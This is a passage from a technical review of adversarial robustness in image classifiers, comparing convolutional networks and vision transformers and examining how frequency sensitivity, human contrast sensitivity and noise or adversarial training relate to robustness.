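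Bai and colleagues also compared the two networks after adversarial training with a one-step attack of size 4/255. DeiT-S failed to learn at first because the attacks and strong augmentation together made the training images too hard, so they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, which solved the problem. The ResNet was less robust than the transformer until Bai and colleagues replaced its ReLU activation with GELU, the smooth activation that transformers normally use.

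| Network after adversarial training | Clean | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU closed its nine-point gap with DeiT-S under AutoAttack, without adding attention or removing any convolution. Bai and colleagues credit GELU's smoothness, which makes adversarial training more effective. The gap also disappeared when they trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without strong augmentation. Its accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%, about the same as the ReLU network's. Using the transformer's optimiser on the ResNet made adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable.

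Differences in training also explained most of the accuracy gap under an attack that pastes small textured patches onto a picture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, which seems to fit the texture explanation. But the ResNet reached 52.4% when the researchers trained it with two of the transformer's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of one picture into another.

### The two families after adversarial training

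Newer results don't show a general advantage for transformers either. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when a stronger attack succeeds. In April 2026, the top two CIFAR-10 entries were both based on WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network. The first had 73.7% robust accuracy and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The top two CIFAR-100 entries were also based on a WideResNet, and the first had 42.7% robust accuracy. These rankings show that a network with small filters can reach the top, but they don't show that convolutional networks are inherently more robust, because they reflect training data and computing power as much as architecture.

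In smaller training runs, transformers and convolutional networks were similarly robust. Shao and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer and a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for only 20 epochs. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the transformer's accuracy was 47.6% and the WideResNet's was 48.4%. With TRADES, the figures were 49.2% and 49.3%. The transformer, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, was three to six percentage points more accurate on clean images.

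Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained transformers and ConvNeXts on ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. In the ConvNeXt that was most robust to L∞ attacks, they had replaced the first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a stack of convolutions. This change improved robustness to L∞ attacks, and helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks. The hybrids of Shao and colleagues, which also process the picture locally before the main layers, became easier to fool under standard training. The effect of early convolutions therefore depends on how the network is trained.

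Swin networks show the same reversal. They were among the easiest to fool after standard training, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) names Swin-L alongside ConvNeXt-L as a large model that performs impressively after adversarial training on ImageNet.

### Where the weakness lies and how large it is

CNNs and transformers do seem to be vulnerable at different frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255. They then low-pass filtered both the attacked and the clean images, starting with only the coarsest content and gradually restoring finer detail, and compared the networks' accuracy on the two sets.

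Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 were almost equally accurate on attacked and clean pictures that contained only low frequencies. As higher frequencies were added, accuracy on attacked pictures rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For the transformers ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy on attacked and clean pictures already differed by 10–20 points at low frequencies. Their accuracy on attacked pictures began to fall earlier and also reached zero once all frequencies were included. The researchers conclude that perturbations reduce accuracy at middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and at low and middle frequencies in transformers.

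Image size could explain part of this difference. Shao and colleagues note that transformers normally receive enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. Enlarging a 32-pixel picture to 224 pixels confines its original content to the lowest 16 of 112 possible cycles. If the transformers in the 2025 experiments received enlarged pictures and the convolutional networks did not, the same pattern would count as lower-frequency for the transformers. The filter was also applied after the attack, so the curves again don't show how much harm an attack limited to one band could do.

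Attacks also transfer less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either type, which suggests that the two types have different weaknesses. Benz and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on ResNet-50. ResNet-18 misclassified 80.6% of the resulting pictures, but ViT-B/16 misclassified only 17.7%, compared with about 9% without an attack. Perturbations computed on ViT-B/16 caused errors on 84.7% of pictures for ViT-L/16 and 31.7% for ResNet-50. One reason may be that the two types rely on different frequencies, but they also divide up the picture differently.

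Frequency therefore helps to explain which perturbations a network is vulnerable to, at least on small images, where Ortega Caro and colleagues found that changing the architecture changed the frequencies of the perturbations. It explains little about how vulnerable the network is. Transformers with low-frequency perturbations still failed on nearly every image, and changing the activation function was enough to make a ResNet as robust as a transformer. The ResNet and DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues matched at 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack would make a good test of this distinction. If PGD restricted to one frequency band at a time harmed the ResNet most at high frequencies and DeiT-S most at low ones, the two networks would be equally robust overall but vulnerable at different frequencies.

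## Comparing human and network frequency channels

The reliance claim compares networks with people, but most of the experiments so far measured only the networks. Psychologists have two methods for measuring how people handle each spatial frequency, and researchers have applied both to networks. The first measures contrast sensitivity, which depends on the faintest pattern an observer can detect at each frequency. The second, critical band masking, adds noise to pictures one octave at a time and measures how much noise stops the observer from recognising what they show.

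### Contrast sensitivity in people

The usual test pattern is a grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave. Its contrast is

c = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the luminances of its brightest and darkest points. Roelofzen, Daghlian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex*, define the contrast sensitivity function as the lowest contrast that people can perceive at each spatial frequency. Researchers usually plot the inverse, so a threshold of 0.5% contrast is a sensitivity of 200.

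Vision scientists measure frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, because the size of a pattern on the retina depends on viewing distance. Human sensitivity peaks at 2–4 cycles per degree, according to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Sensitivity falls at lower frequencies because neighbouring cells damp each other's responses (lateral inhibition), and at higher ones because the eye's optics blur fine detail.

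Converting cycles per image to cycles per degree requires knowing the viewing size. At 60 pixels per degree, typical of a modern monitor, a 224-pixel image covers 3.7 degrees. Its finest wave, at 112 cycles per image, then has 30 cycles per degree, far above the peak of human contrast sensitivity. If the image is enlarged to four times its width, the same wave has 7.5 cycles per degree and is much easier to see. A network receives the same 224×224 values at either size. Whether people can see a detail therefore depends on viewing conditions as well as on its frequency in the image.

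An invisible perturbation need not be high-frequency, because contrast masking can also hide it. In contrast masking, a pattern becomes harder to detect on top of another with similar frequency and orientation. At the frequencies they see best, people can detect contrasts below 1% on a blank background. A wave of ±8/255 around mid-grey has a contrast of about 6% in pixel values, so if people miss one at those frequencies in a photograph of gravel, the gravel may be masking it.

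### Contrast sensitivity in networks

A person can report whether a grating is present, but an image classifier has no output label for "faint stripes". Researchers therefore have to choose how to measure detection in the network, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

*Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) studied networks that output a corrected copy of their input, and measured sensitivity by dividing a grating's amplitude in the output by its amplitude in the input. Among networks trained to remove noise and blur like those in the retinal image, the sensitivity curve closest to the human one differed from it by 11% of peak human sensitivity. Deeper networks were less human-like. The gratings had contrasts of 0.07 to 0.6, which people can see easily, so the test measured how strongly a network passes on visible patterns, not the faintest pattern it can detect.

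Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, came closer to the human procedure. They froze 240 trained networks and trained a linear classifier to decide, from a network's internal features, which of two natural images had more contrast. They then used the classifier to pick which of two images contained a grating. As in humans, the networks' sensitivity to brightness contrast followed an inverted U across frequencies. Their sensitivity to colour contrast was higher at low frequencies. The match with humans was best for networks trained on tasks such as removing noise, but networks trained to recognise objects also had a human-like curve.

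Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrast introduces a bias of its own. They trained nothing. They showed each model a small grating that fades out at its edges and a plain grey field, and compared the two sets of internal features by the angle between them:

S = (1/π) · arccos( F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) )

F_T and F_R are the features for the test pattern and the plain field, and S is 0 when they point in the same direction. If a model shared human contrast sensitivity, every pattern at the human threshold would give about the same small S. The human thresholds come from *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), a model that predicts human contrast sensitivity from colour, size, frequency and luminance.

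Cai and colleagues ran nine tests on the image encoders of 45 large models. None of the models they plotted followed the human curve across frequencies. DINOv2, which learned without labels, was most sensitive at middle frequencies, as people are, while OpenCLIP's responses were irregular. Both models came much closer to people on contrast masking, and roughly matched them on how strong clearly visible gratings appear. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because training photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few faint ones on blank backgrounds. They chose the angle as their distance measure because it agreed with human data better than the others they tried, so the poor match at the threshold is more convincing.

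The two results can both be right. A trained classifier can pick out and amplify a faint trace of the grating, whereas the angle depends on all the features, including many that don't respond to the grating. Neither method uses the network's own mapping from features to a label. Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity for Detecting Some*, compared a network with an ideal observer, a calculation that is given the pattern to look for and makes the best possible use of the image. Their network matched the ideal observer for some patterns but not all.

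Asking the model directly avoids the problem, but the results can change a good deal with the wording of the question, as they did in *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models*. That study used structured questions to test models that take both images and text on noise filtered to particular frequencies. Some models' contrast sensitivity curves resembled people's in shape or in scale, but none did in both.

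Detecting a grating is also a much simpler task than recognising a dog. An observer may see a frequency clearly but ignore it when naming objects, so the claim that observers rely on particular frequencies needs to be tested with a recognition task.

### How critical band masking works

Critical band masking comes from hearing research and was later used to study how people read letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied it to photographs in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, giving people and networks the same task.

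The researchers took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock, and cropped them to 224×224 pixels. They converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. They then added random noise confined to one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255 to 41/255. Including the noise-free pictures, there were 29 conditions.

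Fourteen people recruited online each classified 50 practice pictures and 1,050 test pictures by clicking one of 16 buttons, with no time limit. The 76 networks included convolutional networks, transformers, networks trained without labels and ResNet-50s with adversarial training. For each network, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each of the 16 categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

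For each band, they found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50%. They placed these thresholds on a five-step scale, from 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50% to 4 if the weakest noise was enough. Finally they fitted a bell curve to the seven values:

s(x) = A · e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here x numbers the bands from 0 to 6, A is the height of the curve, μ its centre and σ its spread. Three properties of the channel follow from the fit:

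- bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) octaves
- centre frequency = 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image
- peak noise sensitivity = 2^(A − 4)

The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. A σ of 0.425 gives a bandwidth of 2 × 0.425 × 1.177, or one octave.

### The human channel and the network channels

The fitted human channel is one octave wide and centred at 39.6 cycles per image, so it runs from about 28 to 56 cycles. Noise in that octave stopped people recognising the objects, while noise of the same strength at other frequencies had little effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that people use the same channel for objects as for letters and gratings. They had expected a wider channel for objects, because real objects have features of many sizes.

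The one-octave figure is imprecise. At the reported values, the human curve is about 2 at the bands centred on 28 and 56 cycles and almost 0 at the other five. A narrower curve with σ = 0.3 and a height of 8 would pass through the same points and give a bandwidth of 0.7 octaves. A wider one with σ = 0.6 and a height of 2.8 would miss them by at most about an eighth of a step and give 1.4 octaves. Separate fits for each person gave an average bandwidth of 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. Earlier studies found 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves for letters and one to two for gratings, so the bandwidths for objects, letters and gratings agree only within a wide margin.

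People may use a different frequency channel for faces than for objects. *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition* summarises earlier experiments in which people recognised faces best from a band about two octaves wide, centred on 10 to 15 cycles per face. For a face that spans half the picture, the centre is at 20 to 30 cycles per image, near the lower edge of the channel for objects.

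The networks' channels were wider, from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves, which the researchers summarise as two to four times the human width. Relative to the individual average of 1.43 octaves, they were 1.6 to 4.2 times as wide. ResNet-50's fitted curve has a σ of 1.69, which gives a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves, but its centre is at 39 cycles per image, almost exactly where people's is. Nearly all the other networks' fitted curves are also centred between about 24 and 56 cycles. The networks were therefore sensitive to noise on both sides of the human channel. If they simply relied on finer detail than people do, their channels should be centred at higher frequencies.

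The measurements for individual networks are rough. Each network saw fewer than 40 pictures in each noise condition, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about eight points. The five-step scale adds to the uncertainty, and networks as different as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 ended up with identical fitted curves. In the paper's text, ViT-B has the narrowest channel, at 2.30 octaves, but the σ for ViT-B in the list of fits works out to 3.5 octaves. These problems weaken comparisons between networks but don't threaten the overall finding, since every network's channel was wider than the human average.

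The fixed threshold of 50% is a more serious problem. Suppose noise in the coarsest band costs every network ten points of accuracy. A network that scores 95% without noise drops to 85%, and the method records no sensitivity in that band. A network that scores 55% drops to 45%, and the band counts as part of its channel. Less accurate networks will therefore tend to have wider channels. The researchers report leaving out twelve networks that scored below 50% even without noise. For a fraction of the networks, they also tried measuring accuracy relative to each network's noise-free score, and the channels came out very similar.

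### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also compared the networks' channels with their shape bias, measured with the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. People fit the trend, with the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias.

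The networks with the most shape bias were vision transformers and very large convolutional networks. Their size and extra training data could have raised both their shape bias and their tolerance of noise, without either trait causing the other. Adversarial training goes against the trend. It more than doubled shape bias in experiments by Chen and colleagues, which made networks more like people, but it widened the channel in the masking experiment, which made them less like people.

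To measure robustness, the researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 32 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), more than six times the customary 4/255. They then repeated the analysis with 20 steps at 4/255. The table shows how bandwidth relates to accuracy under attack.

| Networks | Budget of 0.1 (about 26/255) | Budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Wider channel, higher accuracy | No significant relation |
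| All others | Narrower channel, higher accuracy | Narrower channel, higher accuracy |

At the larger budget, the three channel properties together explained 66% of the variance in accuracy among the adversarially trained networks. These were ResNet-50s trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. There were ten of them, or perhaps seven, because the supplement lists those with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 among the networks left out. Three properties unrelated to robustness would on average explain a third of the variance among ten networks and half among seven, so the 66% is probably inflated unless the researchers corrected it for this. The networks also differ only in training budget, so anything that rises steadily with the budget will correlate with robustness, whether or not it contributes to it.

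The choice of attack makes the correlation even harder to interpret. On a 224×224 colour image, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 39, nearly eight times the largest budget used in training. Few networks should remain accurate under such an attack, and any remaining accuracy could mean that PGD failed to find the best perturbation.

Subramanian and colleagues think the correlation vanished at 4/255 because that attack is much weaker, so even light adversarial training was enough to resist it. But 4/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of 6, and there is little reason to expect a network trained at an L2 budget of 0.03 to withstand them. If it did, PGD probably failed to find the strongest perturbations. Running AutoAttack at several budgets would settle the question.

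### Whether a narrower channel would help

The paper ends by advising anyone who wants a more robust network to look for ways to narrow its channel, but its one controlled comparison suggests the opposite. The ResNet-50s differed only in their adversarial training, and the researchers report that accuracy under attack rose and the channel widened as the training budget grew. The bandwidths calculated from the listed fits are less regular, at 4.5 octaves without adversarial training, 3.9 at budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, and 4.9 at 0.1. The widening seems to start only at the larger budgets.

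The advice draws on two other observations, neither of which supports it strongly. People have narrow channels and are hard to fool, but they differ from networks in many other ways. Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels were more accurate under attack. However, standard networks have almost no accuracy left at these budgets, so this trend depends on small differences near zero. Some of those differences may come from masked gradients, a suspected problem with the VOneNet in the set.

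The fixed threshold could explain part of the conflict. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, so less noise pushes a network below 50% in every band, and its channel looks wider even if its preferences among frequencies haven't changed. More accurate classifiers with standard training would have narrower channels for the same reason, and bandwidth would then partly measure accuracy. Reporting the normalised thresholds for all the adversarially trained networks would show how much of the widening remains after normalisation.

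The researchers acknowledge that further experiments are needed to establish whether the relation is causal. In 2026 Shao and colleagues, who studied the cortex-matched networks, trained other networks to favour the human channel. They found that this did not improve robustness and could reduce it.

### From noise sensitivity to use

Researchers using critical band masking infer that an observer uses a frequency band if noise in that band disrupts recognition, and doesn't need the band if the noise doesn't disrupt recognition, but either inference can be wrong.

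An observer can use a frequency band and still tolerate noise in it. Suppose someone can name 90% of objects from low frequencies alone and 90% from middle frequencies alone. Noise in either band leaves the other intact, so accuracy never falls to 50% and noise masking would detect no channel. Filtering the images to one band at a time would show that either band is enough for recognition. Subramanian and colleagues note that noise masking and image filtering give different results in people, and leave the question for later work.

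The kind of noise also matters. An octave centred on 1.75 cycles per image covers about 14 positions on the frequency map, while one centred on 28 covers about 3,700. Noise in the coarsest band therefore looks like a few soft patches of light and shade. People may ignore these patches as they would a shadow, and still use coarse layout to recognise objects.

The eye may set the upper edge of the human channel. If a picture is 3.7 degrees wide, the channel lies at 7.5 to 15 cycles per degree and the octave above it at 15 to 30, where sensitivity is poor. Some of the noise in that octave may have been too faint to see. The participants worked at their own screens, so the size of the pictures on their retinas is unknown. The experiment would need to be repeated at several controlled sizes to separate the frequencies people can't see from those they see but don't use. If the upper edge of the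 channel moved as the picture grew, the limit would be in the eye.

Sensitivity to noise doesn't prove use either. A linear classifier with weights w responds to noise of standard deviation s in band b with an output that varies by

s · ‖w_b‖

where w_b is the part of the weights in that band. The formula doesn't depend on whether photographs contain anything useful there. A network can have weights in a band that contributes nothing to its correct answers, because training had no reason to remove them, and noise in that band will still disturb it. Maiya and colleagues found something consistent with this on ImageNet, where networks trained with most of the finest block frequencies removed lost little or no accuracy. The wide network channel is good evidence that networks respond to frequencies outside the human channel, but weaker evidence that they need them to recognise objects.

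As with Fourier heat maps, tolerance of random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to computed perturbations. A network with a channel as narrow as a person's could still have a gradient large enough for an attacker to exploit within that one octave, which covers about 7,400 positions on the frequency map. Running band-limited PGD inside and outside each network's measured channel would test whether the channel predicts the frequencies where attacks do the most harm.

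## How adversarial training and noise augmentation shift frequency sensitivity

Adversarial training is the most reliable way to make a network harder to fool, and many researchers think it works partly by making the network less sensitive to high frequencies. Training on images with added random noise also lowers that sensitivity and takes much less compute. Comparing both methods with standard training shows the drawbacks of this shift and whether it happens on every dataset.

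### Three networks under the same noise

Yin and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 with standard training, adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation. The noise augmentation adds independent noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation that varies between batches, up to 0.1 (about 26/255).

The Fourier heat map of the network with standard training showed high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones.

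A second test used random noise with a norm of 8, confined to a block of frequencies. The smallest low-frequency block contains only shifts in overall brightness and waves of one cycle per image. Under noise in this block, the network with standard training had less than half the error rate of either the adversarially trained network or the one trained with noise augmentation. Those two networks did far better than the standard one under high-frequency noise. On ImageNet, noise augmentation also raised error under low-frequency noise and lowered it under high-frequency noise, but the researchers did not test an adversarially trained network there.

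A linear model shows why noise that favours no frequency would push a network towards low ones. If a model with weights w predicts a number y from an image x, and n is noise with variance σ², the average squared error is

E[(w·(x + n) − y)²] = E[(w·x − y)²] + σ²‖w‖²

The noise therefore acts as a penalty on large weights. If the image's frequencies vary independently, the best weight at frequency f is

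w(f) = c(f) / (S(f) + σ²)

where S(f) is the image's power at f and c(f) measures how closely its content there follows y. Where the image has 100 times the power of the noise, the weight shrinks by 1%. Where it has a tenth of the power, the weight shrinks by 91%. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so those weights nearly vanish. The low-frequency weights hardly change, but they now carry almost the whole prediction, so noise at low frequencies does relatively more harm.

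Adversarial training has a similar effect on a linear classifier. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the output by ε‖w‖, so training against that attacker also favours small weights.

### Gains and losses on common corruptions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training and noise augmentation both helped against noise and many kinds of blur but hurt under fog and contrast loss. Yin and colleagues wanted to explain this. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five strengths of each corruption. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images.

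| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 92.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast loss | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
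| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Both treatments raised average accuracy, but adversarial training worsened the mean corruption error, another common score. This score divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averages the ratios, so the standard network scores 100 and lower is better. Noise augmentation scored 98, adversarial training 108 and AutoAugment 64. The score gives most weight to corruptions that the standard network handles well. The standard network's error under changed brightness was only 5%, so a rise to 13% gives a ratio of 2.6. Without brightness and fog, adversarial training would have scored about 84.

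Part of each loss also comes from lower accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network was almost exactly as accurate under changed brightness as on clean images, and its accuracy fell 10 points under reduced contrast, compared with 14 for the standard network. Only fog clearly lowered its accuracy more than the standard network's, by 15 points instead of 6. With noise augmentation, the losses were larger and harder to explain by lower clean accuracy, at 22 points under fog and 37 under reduced contrast.

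### Predicting the gains from frequency

To test whether frequency explains these results, Yin and colleagues took the difference between each corrupted image C(X) and its clean version X and measured how much of the difference's energy passes a high-pass filter H:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" (Yin et al., 2019) plots each network's change in accuracy on each corruption, relative to a naturally trained network, against the share of the corruption's energy at high frequencies, and fits a straight line. With noise augmentation and adversarial training, accuracy tended to rise on corruptions with a high share and fall on those with a low one.

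The measure has two weaknesses. As defined, its filter keeps only waves that complete at least three cycles in both directions, so it would count vertical stripes one pixel wide as low-frequency. The measure also does not distinguish adding fine detail from removing it, because noise and blur both change an image at high frequencies.

A network that ignores fine noise may still rely on fine detail. A comparison network trained with a low-pass filter on its input had almost the same average accuracy on corrupted images as the noise-augmented network (83.0% against 82.9%), but the two did well on different corruptions. The filter raised accuracy by 31 points under glass blur and 17 under Gaussian blur, but by only 5 to 7 points under the three kinds of noise. Noise augmentation raised accuracy by 21 to 29 points under noise but lowered it slightly under defocus and motion blur.

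The results on ImageNet-C fit the frequency account better. Noise augmentation raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it under fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. Applying a mild high-pass filter to the input lowered accuracy under noise to 39.8% and raised it under fog to 64.6%.

Frequency alone does not explain a network's robustness to fog. If it did, training on low-frequency noise should protect the network. The researchers tested this by training a network on "fog noise", random noise that matches fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as its heat map showed, but much worse at recognising foggy pictures.

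| Fog strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs hold most of their information at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that fog noise matches only fog's amplitudes. The noise has random phases and is unrelated to the picture, whereas fog also reduces the picture's contrast.

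*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) explains the losses differently. Adversarial training adds many images whose spectra resemble those of the clean training images, which may make a network worse at classifying images with other spectra. On this view, a corruption is harmful when it moves an image's spectrum away from those of the training images, whichever frequencies it changes.

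AutoAugment did better than the other treatments without favouring one end of the spectrum. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations, since the test set contains those corruptions, and it still helped on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. It also had the best average accuracy on ImageNet-C. The researchers credit the variety of its transformations but note that AutoAugment still raises errors at some frequencies.

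### Whether adversarial training moves reliance

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* argues that adversarially trained networks are robust because they associate labels with low frequencies. Its main evidence comes from the test described earlier, which deletes one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images.

A second experiment in the paper adjusted a random image until a network represented it internally in the same way as a target image. The adjustments were mostly at low frequencies for an adversarially trained network and mostly at middle frequencies for a standard one. This suggests that the two networks encode different frequencies, but the experiment again used only CIFAR-10. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from perturbations against an adversarially trained ResNet-20, also on CIFAR-10.

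Maiya and colleagues reply that the shift from high to low frequencies is specific to CIFAR-10, since their networks for TinyImageNet and ImageNet were already biased towards low frequencies before adversarial training. On those datasets, adversarial training changed the deletion scores at all frequencies. They therefore accept that adversarial training has an effect, but not that it changes a network's bias from high to low frequencies.

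They also dispute a claim they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect a network at those frequencies. They trained 64 networks per dataset, each against attacks at a single block frequency, and each network resisted attacks at its own frequency well. But the fog-noise experiment had shown much the same thing, because the network trained on fog noise became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, even though it failed to resist fog itself.

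*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) supports the view that the dataset determines the direction of the shift. It reversed the order of the frequencies in CIFAR-10 images, so that coarse content became fine detail, and then adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 on them. Throughout training, the perturbations stayed at high frequencies, with hardly any energy at low ones, unlike those for ordinary CIFAR-10. The linear model predicts this, because it drops its weights at frequencies where the images have little power. Adversarial training would then favour low frequencies only because photographs have most of their power there.

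### Sensitivity from the gradient

Heat maps require large wave perturbations and thousands of test runs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) instead computes a network's sensitivity to every frequency from its gradient, using one backward pass per image. Because an image is the inverse Fourier transform of its frequency values, the gradient of the loss with respect to those values is, by the chain rule, the Fourier transform of the ordinary pixel gradient, provided that the transform preserves lengths.

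They average the gradient over the colour channels, transform it to get G, and add up the energy in each ring at distance k from the centre of the map:

P_k = Σ |G(u, v)|² over ring k / Σ |G(u, v)|² over all rings

The network's Fourier sensitivity is the list of P_k values, averaged over 1,000 validation images. It leaves out the zero frequency, so it can't show sensitivity to overall brightness. Averaging the channels also cancels any part of the gradient that pushes colours in opposite directions. Because the values are shares, they don't show how large the whole gradient is.

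Standard networks on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle, but InceptionV3 leaned towards low frequencies and a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones. The transformer result is the opposite of what the 2021 comparisons with convolutional networks suggested. Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low ones on SVHN. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets, while noise augmentation shifted sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies.

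The profiles sum energy over rings that contain more components at higher frequencies, so a flat gradient spectrum on CIFAR-10 would peak near 16 cycles per image. The high-frequency peak of standard CIFAR-10 networks may therefore reflect energy spread almost evenly across frequencies. The same problem could help explain conflicting results on CIFAR-100. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity at high frequencies, but Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the low-frequency part of perturbations did more harm. The low-frequency peak after adversarial training is more convincing, because it appears even though summing over rings favours high frequencies.

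On ImageNet, the profiles seem to contradict Maiya and colleagues, since standard networks peaked at middle frequencies and adversarial training moved the peak lower. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring frequency on different scales. The slowest wave in an 8×8 block has 14 cycles across an ImageNet image, and wave number 3 has 42. Krishnamachari and colleagues call frequencies below about 37 cycles low and those from 37 to 75 middle, so a "low-to-middle" block frequency can be a middle frequency on their scale. The block method also can't distinguish a wave of 3 cycles from one of 10, so it would miss a shift between them.

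A network's sensitivity to different frequencies may change without changing which frequencies it needs. Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested ResNet-50s on low-pass filtered images, with the ImageNet networks trained on 25 classes. In the table, r is the highest frequency that the filter keeps, in cycles per image. Filters with r = 5 on CIFAR-10 and r = 37 on ImageNet both keep about 8% of all frequencies.

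| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, r = 11 | CIFAR-10, r = 5 | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, r = 37 | ImageNet subset, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 19.5% | 84.8% | 74.6% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 67.5% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 54.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network far better at recognising blurred images. On the ImageNet subset it made almost no difference, which supports Maiya and colleagues' view of reliance, even though the gradient profiles show that sensitivity changed. However, the ImageNet training used a smaller perturbation per pixel, about 2/255 on average compared with nearly 5/255 on CIFAR-10, so a larger perturbation might have had more effect.

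The ImageNet network still showed the usual drops in accuracy, even though its reliance had not shifted. Under moderately strong fog, accuracy was 44.6% with standard training, 35.0% with noise augmentation and 13.7% with adversarial training. Under contrast loss it was 40.9%, 27.1% and 18.5%. Clean accuracy differed by only three points, so it can't explain these gaps. Noise augmentation also lowered accuracy under defocus blur from 59.2% to 38.8%, although the frequency account predicts a gain because blur mostly removes high frequencies.

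### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues (2025) low-pass filtered attacked images and restored the detail step by step, testing two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks as well as standard ones. As detail returned, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on attacked images rose and levelled off at their robust accuracy, while the standard networks' accuracy collapsed once fine detail was restored. The adversarially trained networks were already less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies, so the damage that remains after adversarial training comes largely from coarse changes to the image.

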